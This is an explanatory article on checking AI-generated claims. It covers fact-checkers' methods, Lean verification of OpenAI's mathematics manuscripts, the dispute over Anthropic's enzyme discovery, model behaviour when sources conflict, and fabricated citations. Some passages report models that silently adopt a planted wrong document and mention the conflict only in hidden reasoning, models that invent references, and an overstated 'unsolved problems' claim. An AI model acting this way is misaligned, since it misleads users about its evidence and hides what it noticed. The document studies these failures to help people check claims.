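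AVeriTeC, the later competition described above, addresses part of this criticism by excluding documents published after the claim and requiring evidence that justifies the verdict. However, each program searches a collection that includes the annotators' documents, so a person has already done much of the tracing. A better test of the source guarantee would give a program a new social media post and require it to find where the claim came from. AI agents that can open links and search old posts are more likely to succeed at this than the programs of 2022, but AVeriTeC's scores don't measure how often they do.

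### Where fact-checkers spend their effort

Procter, Arana-Catania and colleagues (2023) interviewed four fact-checkers, two editors and two data scientists in late 2021 for *Some Observations on Fact-Checking Work with Implications for Computational Support*. The eight interviewees came from the independent British fact-checking organisation Full Fact and a large British news organisation.

Fact-checkers do some of their work before they search for evidence. One described an article that said vaccines "can't stop" the coronavirus spreading. The claim is true if it means that some vaccinated people still catch the virus, but false if it means that vaccination makes no difference. The team had to decide from the rest of the article which meaning the writer intended. A data scientist at Full Fact said fact-checkers had told him that choosing claims involved "hours of debate for every check".

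Full Fact's staff have more work to do once they start looking for documents, because even a familiar topic can have many sources to sift through. They may also need an expert to explain the documents or say where to look. The news organisation consults experts by default, preferably more than one, to protect its reputation for impartiality.

Experts are easy to find on a topic the team has covered for months. By late 2021, the news organisation knew whom to call about COVID-19, but when rumours about 5G mobile networks began, its staff had to search the web for the right people. Full Fact's editor described checking candidates' qualifications, previous statements and possible conflicts of interest, much the same evidence that Goldman recommends to novices. If Full Fact's contacts can't suggest anybody, its staff may cold-call university press offices. They also have to watch for misleading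 names. One interviewee described a group whose name suggested that it supported action on climate change, but it was a coalition of coal producers.

A fact-checker at Full Fact said that the reviewer does virtually as much work as the writer, because the reviewer has to build up the evidence again. At least three people work on every article, and a complex one may involve eight or ten. If the writer needs four hours (an invented figure), the article takes about eight hours of work before the third person reads it.

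The pandemic prevented Procter and colleagues from watching fact-checkers at work, as they had planned. Interviews can show which stages people find laborious, but they don't provide measured times. The earlier figure of hours or days for difficult political claims is therefore still a rough estimate.

A claim can take much less work to check the second time. When a television presenter said that 90 percent of people in hospital with COVID-19 were unvaccinated, one fact-checker already knew from an earlier article that the real figure was about 36 percent. Fact-checkers often consult their organisation's old articles. Such evidence would spoil a dataset, but it is very useful to them because the articles have already been reviewed and link to the original documents.

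The interviewees thought that software could check a claim about the official inflation rate, but that such claims are a tiny fraction of the claims they face. They said this before ChatGPT was released, and the experiments described above suggest that programs can now check many more kinds of claims. But those programs still depend on documents and don't telephone experts.

### How a computer checks a proof

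AI developers now announce findings that by their nature no outside source covers. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, most of them produced by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts cover 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems.

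Nobody can look up whether a new theorem is true, but a proof can make looking it up unnecessary. OpenAI released many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language in which people or models write mathematics precisely enough for a computer to check every step. A very short example is:

```
theorem two_plus_two : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl
```

In Lean, the statement `2 + 2 = 4` can be proved with `rfl`, which makes Lean work out both sides and confirm that they are the same. A research proof may need thousands of steps, and each has to follow from a definition, an axiom (a basic assumption) or something that Lean has already checked. A small part of Lean, called the kernel, checks every proof in the same way, even one written by a model that often hallucinates, and rejects the whole proof if any step fails.

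People who can't follow the mathematics can still check a Lean proof. OpenAI released ten other results with Lean proofs in August. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a company blog post, says that "on the results themselves we have no standing to say anything", but its writers could still download the files and recheck the proofs.

A person still has to compare the formal statement with the claim in the manuscript. This is a support check in which the Lean file is the source. For example, Lean would accept a proof that every even prime greater than 2 is divisible by 7, because no such primes exist and so there are no exceptions. An advanced theorem whose conditions contradict each other also applies to nothing, and this may be much harder to notice. A familiar formula may also mean something different in Lean because of how Lean defines its terms. For example,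 3 minus 5 is 0 in Lean's natural numbers, which have no negative values.

The checker must also make sure the proof doesn't assume what it is supposed to prove, either as an extra axiom or through `sorry`, a placeholder for an unfinished step. Lean can list the axioms a proof uses, so this part is quick. Comparing the statements takes someone who knows the subject, but that person can skip the proof, which is usually much longer.

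Formalising and verifying a proof can take less time than discovering it. In September, OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe fluids. OpenAI said its model took about 88 hours to develop the solution and 17 more to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Those 17 hours include translating the argument into Lean, so rerunning the finished proof should take much less time.

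A Lean proof can't establish that a result is new or that its authors have given proper credit. Scientific American reports that experts say two of the most exciting August results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. OpenAI's press release had said that there had been no progress on the problems' main results for at least a decade.

A literature search can sometimes show that a result isn't new by finding it in an earlier paper, but unsuccessful searches, however many, can't prove that it is new. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had found the solutions in existing papers. Thomas Bloom, who owns the website that listed the problems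 as "open", used that word for any problem he didn't know a solution to.

### Results without formal proofs

About 42 percent of the main results in OpenAI's October release have Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). If each of the 372 families has one main result, about 216 main results have no Lean proof. OpenAI warned that results without formal proofs could contain errors.

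The first errors emerged within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. It also revised 14 others, correcting proofs, statements and an outdated citation. News reports disagree about who found the problem. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* attributes the discovery to OpenAI's internal audit, while Infobae credits outside experts. The case shows why the manuscripts shouldn't be treated as independent sources, since one mistake led to the withdrawal of three of them.

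The number of failed attempts also matters. Suppose the model wrote a convincing but wrong proof for just 1 percent of the roughly 4,000 problems, and OpenAI could not tell these proofs from correct ones. The release would then contain about 40 wrong results. Lean would have rejected these proofs, so the wrong results would all be among the 216 without formal proofs, and nearly one in five of those 216 would be wrong. The 1 percent is invented, but a low error rate per attempt can mean a much higher error rate among published results. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to also publish the problems that its model could not solve.

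An earlier test gives some idea of how reliable such proofs are. In February 2026, mathematicians ran First Proof, a challenge with ten research problems whose solutions they had kept encrypted. OpenAI attempted all ten, and its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that "correctness is hard to establish without expert review". Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that after expert feedback, OpenAI considered at least five of its proofs likely to be correct. Experts had found a mistake in another proof that OpenAI had been confident about. The October model is newer and may well be better, but the test shows that a proof needs checking even when the model's developer is confident in it.

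Checking is slow without Lean. Scientific American expected experts to need days to vet the First Proof submissions. If one expert needed three days for each of the 216 unformalised results, checking them all would take about 650 working days. The model used, on average, about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing per result.

Outside verdicts on the October release are mostly first impressions. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some of the proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), he found only seven of them relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. He said mathematicians would take time to accept the results. Michael Douglas of Harvard was much more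 enthusiastic and called the release the start of a new era. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the independent advisory group OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the findings. At the end of November, Infobae's account of the release still relied on mathematicians' reactions from October.

Some manuscripts are hard to check because they are hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, says a senior colleague tried to read one about a favourite problem of his and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Lee also asked ChatGPT about the release, and its answer described at least one of the high-profile results as "a serious hallucination". That is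 a reason to check the proof more closely, but it doesn't show that the proof is wrong, since a language model can be wrong about proofs too.

### Anthropic's enzyme and the Copenhagen group

Biology has no equivalent of Lean. On September 23, 2026, Anthropic announced that its model had "autonomously discovered" a system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria (*Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, 2026). The new system contains a series of regularly spaced DNA repeats, as does CRISPR, a natural defence system in bacteria that scientists have turned into a tool for editing genes.

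*Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) describes how about 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours examining more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The agents narrowed about 3,500 candidate systems down to 20. One agent noticed a long series of repeats next to an enzyme and searched the scientific literature for earlier descriptions of it. Anthropic's scientists then found in the laboratory that the repeats produce a set of short RNA molecules. They named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptase.

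The enzyme was already known, but Anthropic claimed that Claude appeared to be the first to recognise other parts of the system, including the series of repeats and a partner protein whose function is unknown. The results came out as a preprint, before peer review. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called them "preliminary" but said the system might be a new mechanism for gene editing, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*.

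Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same systems for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), reprinted from the New York Times, gives his account. Mestre found the enzymes in 2022, and his group nicknamed them "jumbotrons" after the large "jumbo" viruses that carry them. He says the group identified the repeats and the partner protein more than a year before Anthropic's announcement, but it had not yet published its findings.

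The group had also used Claude regularly for three years, for tasks such as writing code and drafting manuscripts. Mestre had given it drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about jumbotrons. He was struck that Anthropic's agents had chosen data from the same 2022 experiment that his group had analysed a year earlier. He is concerned that Anthropic trained later models on this material, although he accepts that the overlap could be a coincidence. Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its biology team had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system.

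Both sides could be telling the truth, because a system can be absent from the literature and still be familiar to specialists. Several separate questions are involved, and they require different evidence:

| Question | Evidence that could settle it | Position at the end of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Had anyone published a description of the repeats and the partner protein? | A literature search, if it finds one | Anthropic knew of none |
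| Do the repeats produce short RNAs? | An experiment that other laboratories can repeat | Yes, according to Anthropic's own experiments |
| Can the system edit genes? | Further experiments | Unknown |
| Did anyone know about the system before Claude found it? | Other groups' dated drafts, messages and data | Mestre says his group did, and has shown records to reporters |
| Did Claude benefit from Mestre's work? | Anthropic's training records and the agents' logs | Anthropic says it did not train on user transcripts; Mestre is unsure |

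No literature search could have found the Copenhagen group's unpublished manuscript. A patent search might have found the enzymes, because a company Mestre had advised included them in a patent it filed in 2023. But Anthropic never claimed the enzymes were new, so the patent would contradict Anthropic's claim only if it also described the repeats or the partner protein.

Asking a specialist might have worked better. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes and the University of California, San Francisco, told the New York Times that he had been talking with Mestre about the systems for years and that many people in the field knew of them. British fact-checkers would probably have called someone like him. Such a call takes little effort, but the caller has to know whom to ask, and the specialist may have promised to keep a colleague's unpublished work confidential.

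The New York Times also reviewed Slack messages, figures and other materials from Mestre, which seemed to show that Claude had been extensively involved in his research. These materials are good evidence of what his group knew and shared, but they can't show what Anthropic did with the information, because Anthropic owns the records that could show this. An outside auditor could search the training data for passages from Mestre's drafts and read the agents' logs to see what led them to the repeats. Finding the passages would make his suspicion much more plausible. If they weren't there, the auditor would still have to rule out other routes, such as a colleague's document describing the same findings in different words.

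Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the Navier–Stokes problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denied. Checking a proof in Lean can't settle that dispute, because it would show only that the proof is correct, not whose ideas it used.

Researchers can also use unpublished work to test an AI system. Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025), in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, point out that an AI-generated hypothesis can take decades to validate. They avoided the wait by asking their system a question about bacteria that had already taken years of experiments to answer, then comparing its hypothesis with the results, which were still unpublished. As with the fact-checking datasets, this works only if the answer hasn't leaked, which may be hard for a laboratory to guarantee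 if it uses the same AI system to draft its manuscripts.

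## Experiments and surveys on claims where sources disagree

For some claims, a search finds many sources that contradict one another. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, cite an earlier finding that searches on 25 percent of general-knowledge questions return contradictory evidence, even when the questions are unambiguous. A checker that approves a claim as soon as one page supports it will miss these conflicts. How it should handle a conflict depends on why the sources disagree.

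### Why sources disagree

Sources may disagree because one is out of date. For *DRAGged into Conflicts*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) searched Google for the number of countries that have recognised same-sex marriage and found pages giving 35, 37 and 38. The checker has to work out which date each count refers to. One page starts with 32 countries in 2022 and then adds three more, so a program that looked for a number next to a year might report 32 instead of 35.

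Sources may also disagree because they define a word differently. King Fahd International Airport in Saudi Arabia is the world's biggest airport by area, while Atlanta's airport has the most passengers. Both can correctly be called the biggest, so the checker has to find out which meaning the claim's author intended, or give both answers.

Sometimes the evidence is unsettled. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) gives the example of whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer. An article arguing that it is linked reports a study that found a 13 percent higher cancer risk among people who consumed large quantities of artificial sweeteners. An article arguing that it is not mentions a study of 100,000 French adults that found a slightly higher risk but could not prove that aspartame caused it. The two articles are probably about the same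 study, so the checker has to go back to the research and judge how strong it is.

A dispute may also be partly about values. Whether unlimited vacation time is good for employees depends partly on facts, such as how many days off they take, and partly on how much someone values flexibility over a guaranteed number of days. A checker can verify the facts but should leave the value judgment to the reader.

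Sources also disagree because one of them is wrong. One web page says that the fifth season of the television series *Prison Break* came out on May 30, 2017, which was the day it ended. Cattan and colleagues had experts examine the search results for 458 queries, and the experts put only five of them in this category. The researchers chose queries that were likely to produce conflicts, so their counts don't show how common each type of conflict is in ordinary searches.

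### How often professional fact-checkers agree

If trained people with time to investigate often disagreed about a claim, it would make little sense to expect one right verdict from a program. The political scientist Chloe Lim compared PolitiFact with the Washington Post's Fact Checker and found that only about one in ten statements had been checked by both. Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017) reprints the abstract of her working paper, which puts their agreement on the shared statements at a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, where 1 would be perfect agreement. She considered this much too low by the standards of social science. The published version, *Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018), is milder and reports that the two organisations did fairly well on clear-cut statements.

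Researchers at Penn State reached a much more favourable conclusion. According to the university, Sian Lee and colleagues collected more than 24,000 articles that fact-checkers published between January 2016 and August 2022. Their software compared the wording of the claims and found 749 that both Snopes and PolitiFact appeared to have checked. *Matching claims for the four fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) counts about 1,800 articles from the other two organisations in the study. If the rest came from Snopes and PolitiFact, about 7 percent of their articles had a match.

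*Fact checkers tend to agree on validity of news* (2023) reports only one conflicting verdict between Snopes and PolitiFact. The conflict arose because PolitiFact took the word "anyone" to mean "any American" and rated the claim mostly false, while Snopes read the word differently. More evidence would not have resolved this disagreement, because it was about a definition.

However, two ratings can differ without conflicting. A reader commenting on an article by Crowley (2023), PolitiFact's copy chief, quotes a figure of 521 identical ratings, which would be 70 percent of the 749 claims. The other 30 percent apparently differed in ways the researchers did not count as conflicts. The reader also objects that Snopes and PolitiFact use different scales, so somebody has to decide which ratings are equivalent even to call two of them "identical".

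Lim and Lee may have found similar levels of agreement. Kappa is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

If two organisations each used five ratings equally often, they would agree by chance on 20 percent of claims. A kappa of 0.52 would then mean they gave the same rating to about 62 percent of claims, not far from 70 percent. Lim treated any difference between ratings as disagreement, while Lee and colleagues looked for verdicts that contradicted each other. The claims also differed, since Lim studied politicians' statements, while Snopes checks many internet rumours, which are often plainly false.

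A third study, *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023), supports this explanation. It compared how the Washington Post and PolitiFact rated false and misleading statements by Donald Trump. The two agreed only moderately on how deceptive the statements were but never disagreed about their basic truth or falsehood. The Post had also checked 77.4 percent of the statements that PolitiFact had, a much larger overlap than Lim found, probably because both organisations followed the president closely. Since the sample consisted of false and misleading statements, the study provides little evidence of how the two would rate borderline claims.

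Individual fact-checkers also use the scales differently. *Rating preference across authors* (2023), an appendix to the Penn State study, shows that some Snopes writers gave more extreme ratings, such as "false", and others more middle ratings, such as "mixture". The writers may have received different kinds of claims, but Poynter (2017) also calls rating an editorial rather than a scientific method and warns that editors' standards may shift over time. Anyone who tests a program against fact-checkers' verdicts should therefore trust the difference between "true" and "false" much more than the difference between "half true" and "mostly false".

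### What a single label hides

Most datasets for automated fact-checking give each claim one label. AVeriTeC excludes claims on which annotators could not agree, while *AmbiFC* (2021) is about checking ambiguous claims. A single label can hide ambiguity. Suppose five people compare a claim with a passage, and three consider it supported while two consider it refuted. The majority label is "supported", the same as if all five had agreed. If the two dissenters noticed a second reasonable meaning, a program trained on such labels gets no signal that the claim is ambiguous.

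Liu and colleagues tested a program that labels each page as supporting a claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. One page says that experts disagree about whether cats can read human emotions, then concludes that there is no scientific evidence that they can. The dataset labels this page as supporting the claim that cats can truly understand human emotions, while the program labelled it a contradiction. Neither label describes the page well. The researchers examined 50 mismatches between the program and the dataset and attributed 11 to pages that were inconsistent in this way. Another 28 came from dataset labels that were wrong or noisy, some because the answer had since changed.

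### What makes a page convincing to a model

Wan and colleagues tested which features of a page influence a model's answer. They had GPT-4 write controversial yes-or-no questions and collected paragraphs from the web that argued for each answer. They showed a model one paragraph from each side, in both orders, and told it to use only those texts. A paragraph's win rate was the share of these pairings in which the model gave the answer that paragraph argued for. The five models they tested, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, are now old.

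Relevance to the question had the most effect on a paragraph's win rate. Adding the line "The following text is about the question", followed by the question itself, raised the win rate substantially even though it added no evidence. Adding scientific references or making the tone more objective had little effect or made the paragraph less convincing. Wan and colleagues left out web addresses and publication dates, so they couldn't test whether a page's publisher affected the models' answers.

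Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested how 13 models that anyone can download choose between conflicting claims. They used fictional people, places and organisations, so the models could not know the answers in advance. Each model had to choose between two tables that differed in one detail, such as a date of birth. When the researchers attributed the tables to invented sources, the models generally favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users.

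Repetition overturned this ranking. When a table from one social media user appeared twice, all the models favoured it over the government's table. But when a single table named two social media users as its sources, the models still favoured the government's. This means they were responding to repeated text rather than to the number of people behind it. The second copy adds no evidence on Goldman's account of choosing between experts. Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore simple repetition helped but usually didn't restore the original ranking.

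These models are mostly from 2024 and early 2025, and they had to answer without reasoning first, so current models may do better. The results still suggest that a source's relevance and standing both influence models, and that superficial changes to the text can matter more.

### How models answer when sources conflict

Cattan and colleagues gave models a more complex task than choosing between two tables. The models had to write an answer from an average of about nine Google results per query, and the researchers defined a suitable response for each type of conflict. For example, if some sources are out of date, the answer should prioritise the latest information, and if the question is contested, it should summarise the different views neutrally. A language model judged whether the answers followed these definitions, and its judgments matched human ones on 89 percent of a sample of 100.

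The following table shows the share of suitable answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its reasoning mode on:

| Type of conflict | Ordinary prompt | Model predicts the type first | Correct type in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 74.7% | 90.1% |
| Different but compatible answers | 83.3% | 83.3% | 94.7% |
| Outdated or false source | 74.2% | 75.8% | 80.3% |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 36.2% | 73.3% | 87.9% |

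On contested questions, models tended to present only one view or strongly favour one. But across all the queries, the search results supported about 96 percent of the factual sentences in Gemini's answers to the ordinary prompt. Checking whether the sources supported each sentence would therefore have found little wrong with many one-sided answers. When models first predicted the type of conflict, they scored much higher on contested questions but slightly lower when the sources agreed.

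Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, repeated the test with newer models. Gemini 3.8 Flash named the right type for 70 percent of 406 queries, compared with 61 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The newer model cost $3.65 per 1,000 queries. They also tested 11 cheaper models that choose from fixed options instead of writing text. These models were right 50 to 67 percent of the time and cost at most $0.41 per 1,000 queries.

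Removing the publication dates had no measurable effect on any of the models tested this way. Khatri and colleagues think the models detect old information from words such as "former" and "as of", and from conflicting values. If so, old information may be harder for them to detect on a page without such wording.

The effect of predicting the type on the answer is less clear. According to one judge model, predictions from Gemini 2.5 Flash raised the share of suitable answers from 87.9 to 91.6 percent. According to another, the share fell from 91.1 to 89.7 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The correct type improved answers according to both judges, so better predictions would probably help.

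Asking a model for balance doesn't seem to be enough to keep disputed claims out of its answers. Liu and colleagues gave three models, including GPT-5.4-Mini, conflicting pages on 100 contested questions. They split the answers into atomic claims and counted those that at least one page supported and another contradicted. These made up 51 percent of GPT-5.4-Mini's claims with an ordinary prompt and 50 percent with the strongest of the prompts that asked for balance.

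One bad page is enough to put a claim in this group, so this doesn't mean that half the claims were wrong. The published figures imply that, on average, at most about 28 percent of the relevant pages contradicted each of GPT-5.4-Mini's disputed claims. The model seems to have sided mostly with the majority of pages, which is reasonable, but the majority can be misleading if the pages copy one another.

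A model may also notice a conflict without telling the user. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) selected questions that five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, already answered correctly and reliably, then gave the models a document that argued for a wrong answer. On most of the question sets, the models usually adopted the document's answer, and only about a third of responses mentioned the conflict. Gemini and two open-weight models mentioned it much more often in their reasoning, which users often don't see, than in the explanation they gave the user.

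Without search, readers are even less likely to learn that sources disagree. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models 1,094 questions about obscure facts on which web sources differ. The best model, Kimi K3, gave every documented answer to 52.4 percent of the questions and usually gave one of the answers to the rest. Some of these omissions may be harmless. For example, a model asked for Mother Teresa's reported birth date loses credit if it gives only the usual date, August 26, 1910, and leaves out August 27.

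### Giving a verdict or reporting the disagreement

A checker can rank sources by reliability and base its verdict on the best ones. This works well when the reader has to act and one source is clearly in a better position to know. Someone who asks whether a recall affects their heart medication needs the regulator's latest notice, not a summary of what six websites say. A fixed ranking can also keep repetition from swaying the verdict, because repeating a rumour doesn't raise the rank of its source.

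The added work is building the ranking, keeping it up to date and deciding on exceptions. The work per claim may be small if one ranking serves many claims, but a mistake in the ranking will then affect all of them. Schuster and colleagues argue that no ranking that ignores context is perfect. The models in their experiment generally favoured newspapers over individuals, but they cite a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. They also point out that special interests can capture institutions.

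An organisation can rank sources by adopting ratings from a company such as NewsGuard or by writing its own list. Otherwise, the developers of the search engine and the model largely set the ranking through the results they show and the way they train the model, and readers may not know what they chose. Wan and colleagues note that people judge websites differently and may not want a model to decide for them which sources to trust. A published list that users can change would answer part of this objection, but users could also exclude sources they dislike.

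Alternatively, a checker can report the disagreement. This makes the most sense when the evidence is unsettled or the dispute is about values, because the sources then can't justify a verdict. For example, a checker should tell a person with diabetes who is thinking about fasting that a few small studies found benefits and that other sources advise against it. The person can then ask a doctor which applies to them.

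A program can report disagreements between sources cheaply, but this leaves more work for the reader. At the price Khatri and colleagues paid for Gemini 3.8 Flash, checking all 100 claims in a hypothetical report for conflicting sources would cost about 37 cents, plus the cost of finding the pages. If sources conflict on 25 of those claims and the reader takes four minutes to think through each one, the reader spends 100 minutes, which is worth $100 at $60 an hour.

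This policy can also make settled questions look disputed. Khatri and colleagues took 96 queries on which the sources agreed and rewrote one page for each so that it gave a wrong answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash reported some difference between the sources for 72 percent of the altered sets and 25 percent of the unaltered ones. It identified misinformation in only 52 percent of the altered sets. Someone who gets one false page into the search results might therefore create an apparent controversy.

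A checker that reports disagreement still has to rank sources. Cattan and colleagues want answers to contested questions to present all the "authoritative perspectives", so somebody has to decide which perspectives are authoritative. This choice matters less than it would for a verdict, because the reader sees more than one side, but the reader won't see any view the checker leaves out.

The better policy depends on why the sources conflict. A checker should give the latest figure when the others are out of date and state the definition when sources use different ones. It should report the disagreement when the evidence is unsettled, and separate facts from preferences when values are involved. Even Gemini 3.8 Flash misidentified the type of conflict for 30 percent of queries, so a checker that gives a verdict should also show which sources it rejected and why.

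## Evidence on AI-generated text among the sources

Sources may also agree because they all repeat a language model's mistake. For example, a model might write, falsely, that velotrine halves the number of migraine days, and the sentence might end up on the web.

If a health website publishes the text and a reader later asks the same model about velotrine, the model may find its own sentence in a web search and cite that page. The citation passes checks that the page exists and that it supports the claim. But the model would probably have written the sentence whether or not it was true, so the page, like the copied sources discussed earlier, is hardly evidence for the claim.

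The page might instead come from another company's model, which can sometimes provide a second opinion. But the two models can make the same mistake, because they may have learned from many of the same websites and developers may have trained both to guess. This citation also passes both checks. Only a truth check against evidence from outside the models, such as the trial's data, can reveal the error.

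A person can also pass the error on. Suppose a doctor copies the sentence and its reference to Hartmann from a chatbot into a review article, and a model then cites the review. The model's citation passes the ordinary checks because the review is genuine and supports the claim. The checker can still catch the error by applying the same checks to the review's own reference, which would show either that the Hartmann article doesn't exist or that it reports a fall from ten migraine days to eight. If the doctor left out the reference, the checker has nothing to look up.

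### How an invented reference gets a record

Even checking that a cited work exists can fail once enough people have cited a work that doesn't. The librarian Aaron Tay, in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, explains how this happens in Google Scholar. The search engine collects papers, extracts their references and tries to match each one to a work already in its index. If it finds no match, it may create a placeholder record labelled "CITATION", with the title and authors from the citing papers. The placeholder has no abstract and usually no link to a text, but it has a citation count. Tay suspects that Google Scholar creates one only after several papers have cited the same work.

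Placeholders are useful for real works that Google Scholar can't reach, such as print-only books, but they also create records for invented works. Tay describes a nonexistent education paper with 43 citations. Its supposed authors are real and have published together on related topics. Some of the citing papers are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT, so a person may have created the reference by confusing two papers or miscopying one. But he warns that these citing papers come from very poor sources and that their dates may be wrong.

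He then asked ChatGPT to find the paper. The free version, which ran GPT-5.2 Instant, answered that it existed and pointed to a journal's web page that only cited it. The paid version sometimes identified it as fake because it found a social media post about the problem, but the answer changed with the wording of the question. He tested only one reference, on models that are no longer the newest, so the test gives no error rate. An automated checker has to avoid mistaking a citation of a paper for the paper itself, and RefChecker's second pass does this by ignoring mentions in other papers' reference lists.

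The record can also spread to library software, which can turn a reference on a journal's website into what looks like a catalogue entry, with a button for requesting a copy from another library. In *When Citations Lead Nowhere*, Han, Manoharan and colleagues also warn that researchers can mistake a Google Scholar listing for proof that a paper exists. They examined more than 3,200 peer-reviewed papers from 2023 to 2025, mostly on AI in education, and found 69 (about 2.2 percent) with at least one reference they could not verify. Some of those references may be to real but obscure publications.

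According to Tay, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar don't seem to create placeholders, so a program that relies on them avoids this problem. But they can wrongly match an invented reference to a real work with a similar title. The real work then gains a false citation, and the invented reference appears to have passed the check.

Google Scholar seems to have made this kind of loose match when it alerted the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac to a dental paper's garbled reference to his preprint. The match helped in this case because Cabanac could recognise the error. His research, according to Naddaf and Quill, is about spotting fabricated papers.

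Most invented citations are less likely to reach someone who would spot them through a citation alert. On arXiv, Zhao and colleagues found that authors named in hallucinated citations were 22 percent less likely than those named in real ones to match an existing researcher's profile. If a named author doesn't exist, nobody receives the alert. Where the names did match, they tended to belong to prominent researchers, who had 69 percent more publications than those named in comparable real citations. People who are cited that often may not look closely at every alert.

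The journal corrected the dental paper, but a correction doesn't reach anyone who has already copied the reference. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* warns that papers that repeat a fabricated reference create chains of false attribution that are hard to undo. In a later article, Tay considers this especially risky in evidence reviews, which can repeat an unreliable paper's claims until a field appears to agree on them. One of the researchers behind the *Lancet* audit pointed out to Retraction Watch that better models would not remove the existing records. A future model that never invented a reference could still find an old fabricated one on the web and cite it.

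### Do models repeat the same inventions?

An invented reference gains a record more easily if a model gives it to many people. The researchers behind *GhostCite* tested this by sending models the same request several times, with the same topic, settings and number of references. They then calculated

stability = 1 − (number of different titles) ÷ (total number of citations).

The highest average score for any model's invented references was 0.23, the score a model would get if it produced 100 invented references across all runs with 77 different titles among them. For genuine references, the highest average was 0.58. The researchers infer that models recall well-known papers repeatedly but make up references more arbitrarily.

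A user could therefore ask the same question again and be suspicious of any reference that doesn't reappear. This takes almost no effort, but it's a weak test because many genuine references also fail to reappear. It also gives false reassurance about invented references that the model repeats, which are the ones most likely to end up in several papers.

Repeats can add up even if they are rare. Suppose 20,000 authors ask a model for references on a topic, and one invented title appears in 0.1 percent of the lists. Twenty authors would then receive it. (These figures are made up, and real authors word their requests differently, which probably makes repeats less common than in the *GhostCite* test.)

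People can also spread an invented reference by copying it from one another. Tay cites a 2003 estimate by Simkin and Roychowdhury that only about a fifth of the people who cite a paper have read it. He doubts that models learn invented references from their training text, because each one appears there too rarely, but he knows of no study that has tested this.

The audit by Zhao and colleagues accepted titles that several papers had cited, a rule that would let through a widely copied invented reference. The rule is sensible, since several papers will often cite a technical report that no database lists, and without it the program would flag many more genuine works. But it makes the audit more likely to underestimate how many references are invented. If existing invented references spread over time while models produced fewer new ones, an audit with this rule could report an improvement even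 as more papers cited works that don't exist.

### The KPMG report

Readers who can't check a source often rely on its publisher's reputation. In October 2025, the accounting and consulting firm KPMG published a report on how companies use AI agents to serve customers. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI text and faulty citations, investigated the report in June 2026. Its *Chasing the Hallucinations* concludes that only five of the KPMG report's 45 citations accurately point to real sources.

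Of the 40 citations, 28 seem to refer to real sources but have wrong titles, authors or dates, and the other 12 are too vague to identify, so the count doesn't mean that KPMG cited 40 works that don't exist. One of those 12 cites "Finance and Banking Services by Tatra banka", a 2025 work by a Slovak bank, which could refer to almost any page on the bank's website.

GPTZero also judged whether the sources it had identified supported KPMG's text. Comparing its two lists gives these counts:

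| GPTZero's verdict on the citation | Source supports the text | Partly supports it | Does not support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Altered, "hallucination" (16) | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Altered, "unsure" (12) | 5 | 1 | 6 |

Only one of the five accurate citations led to a source that fully supported the text, while six of the 16 "hallucinations" did. The sample is small, but a reader who trusted the claims with accurate citations and dismissed the rest would often have been wrong.

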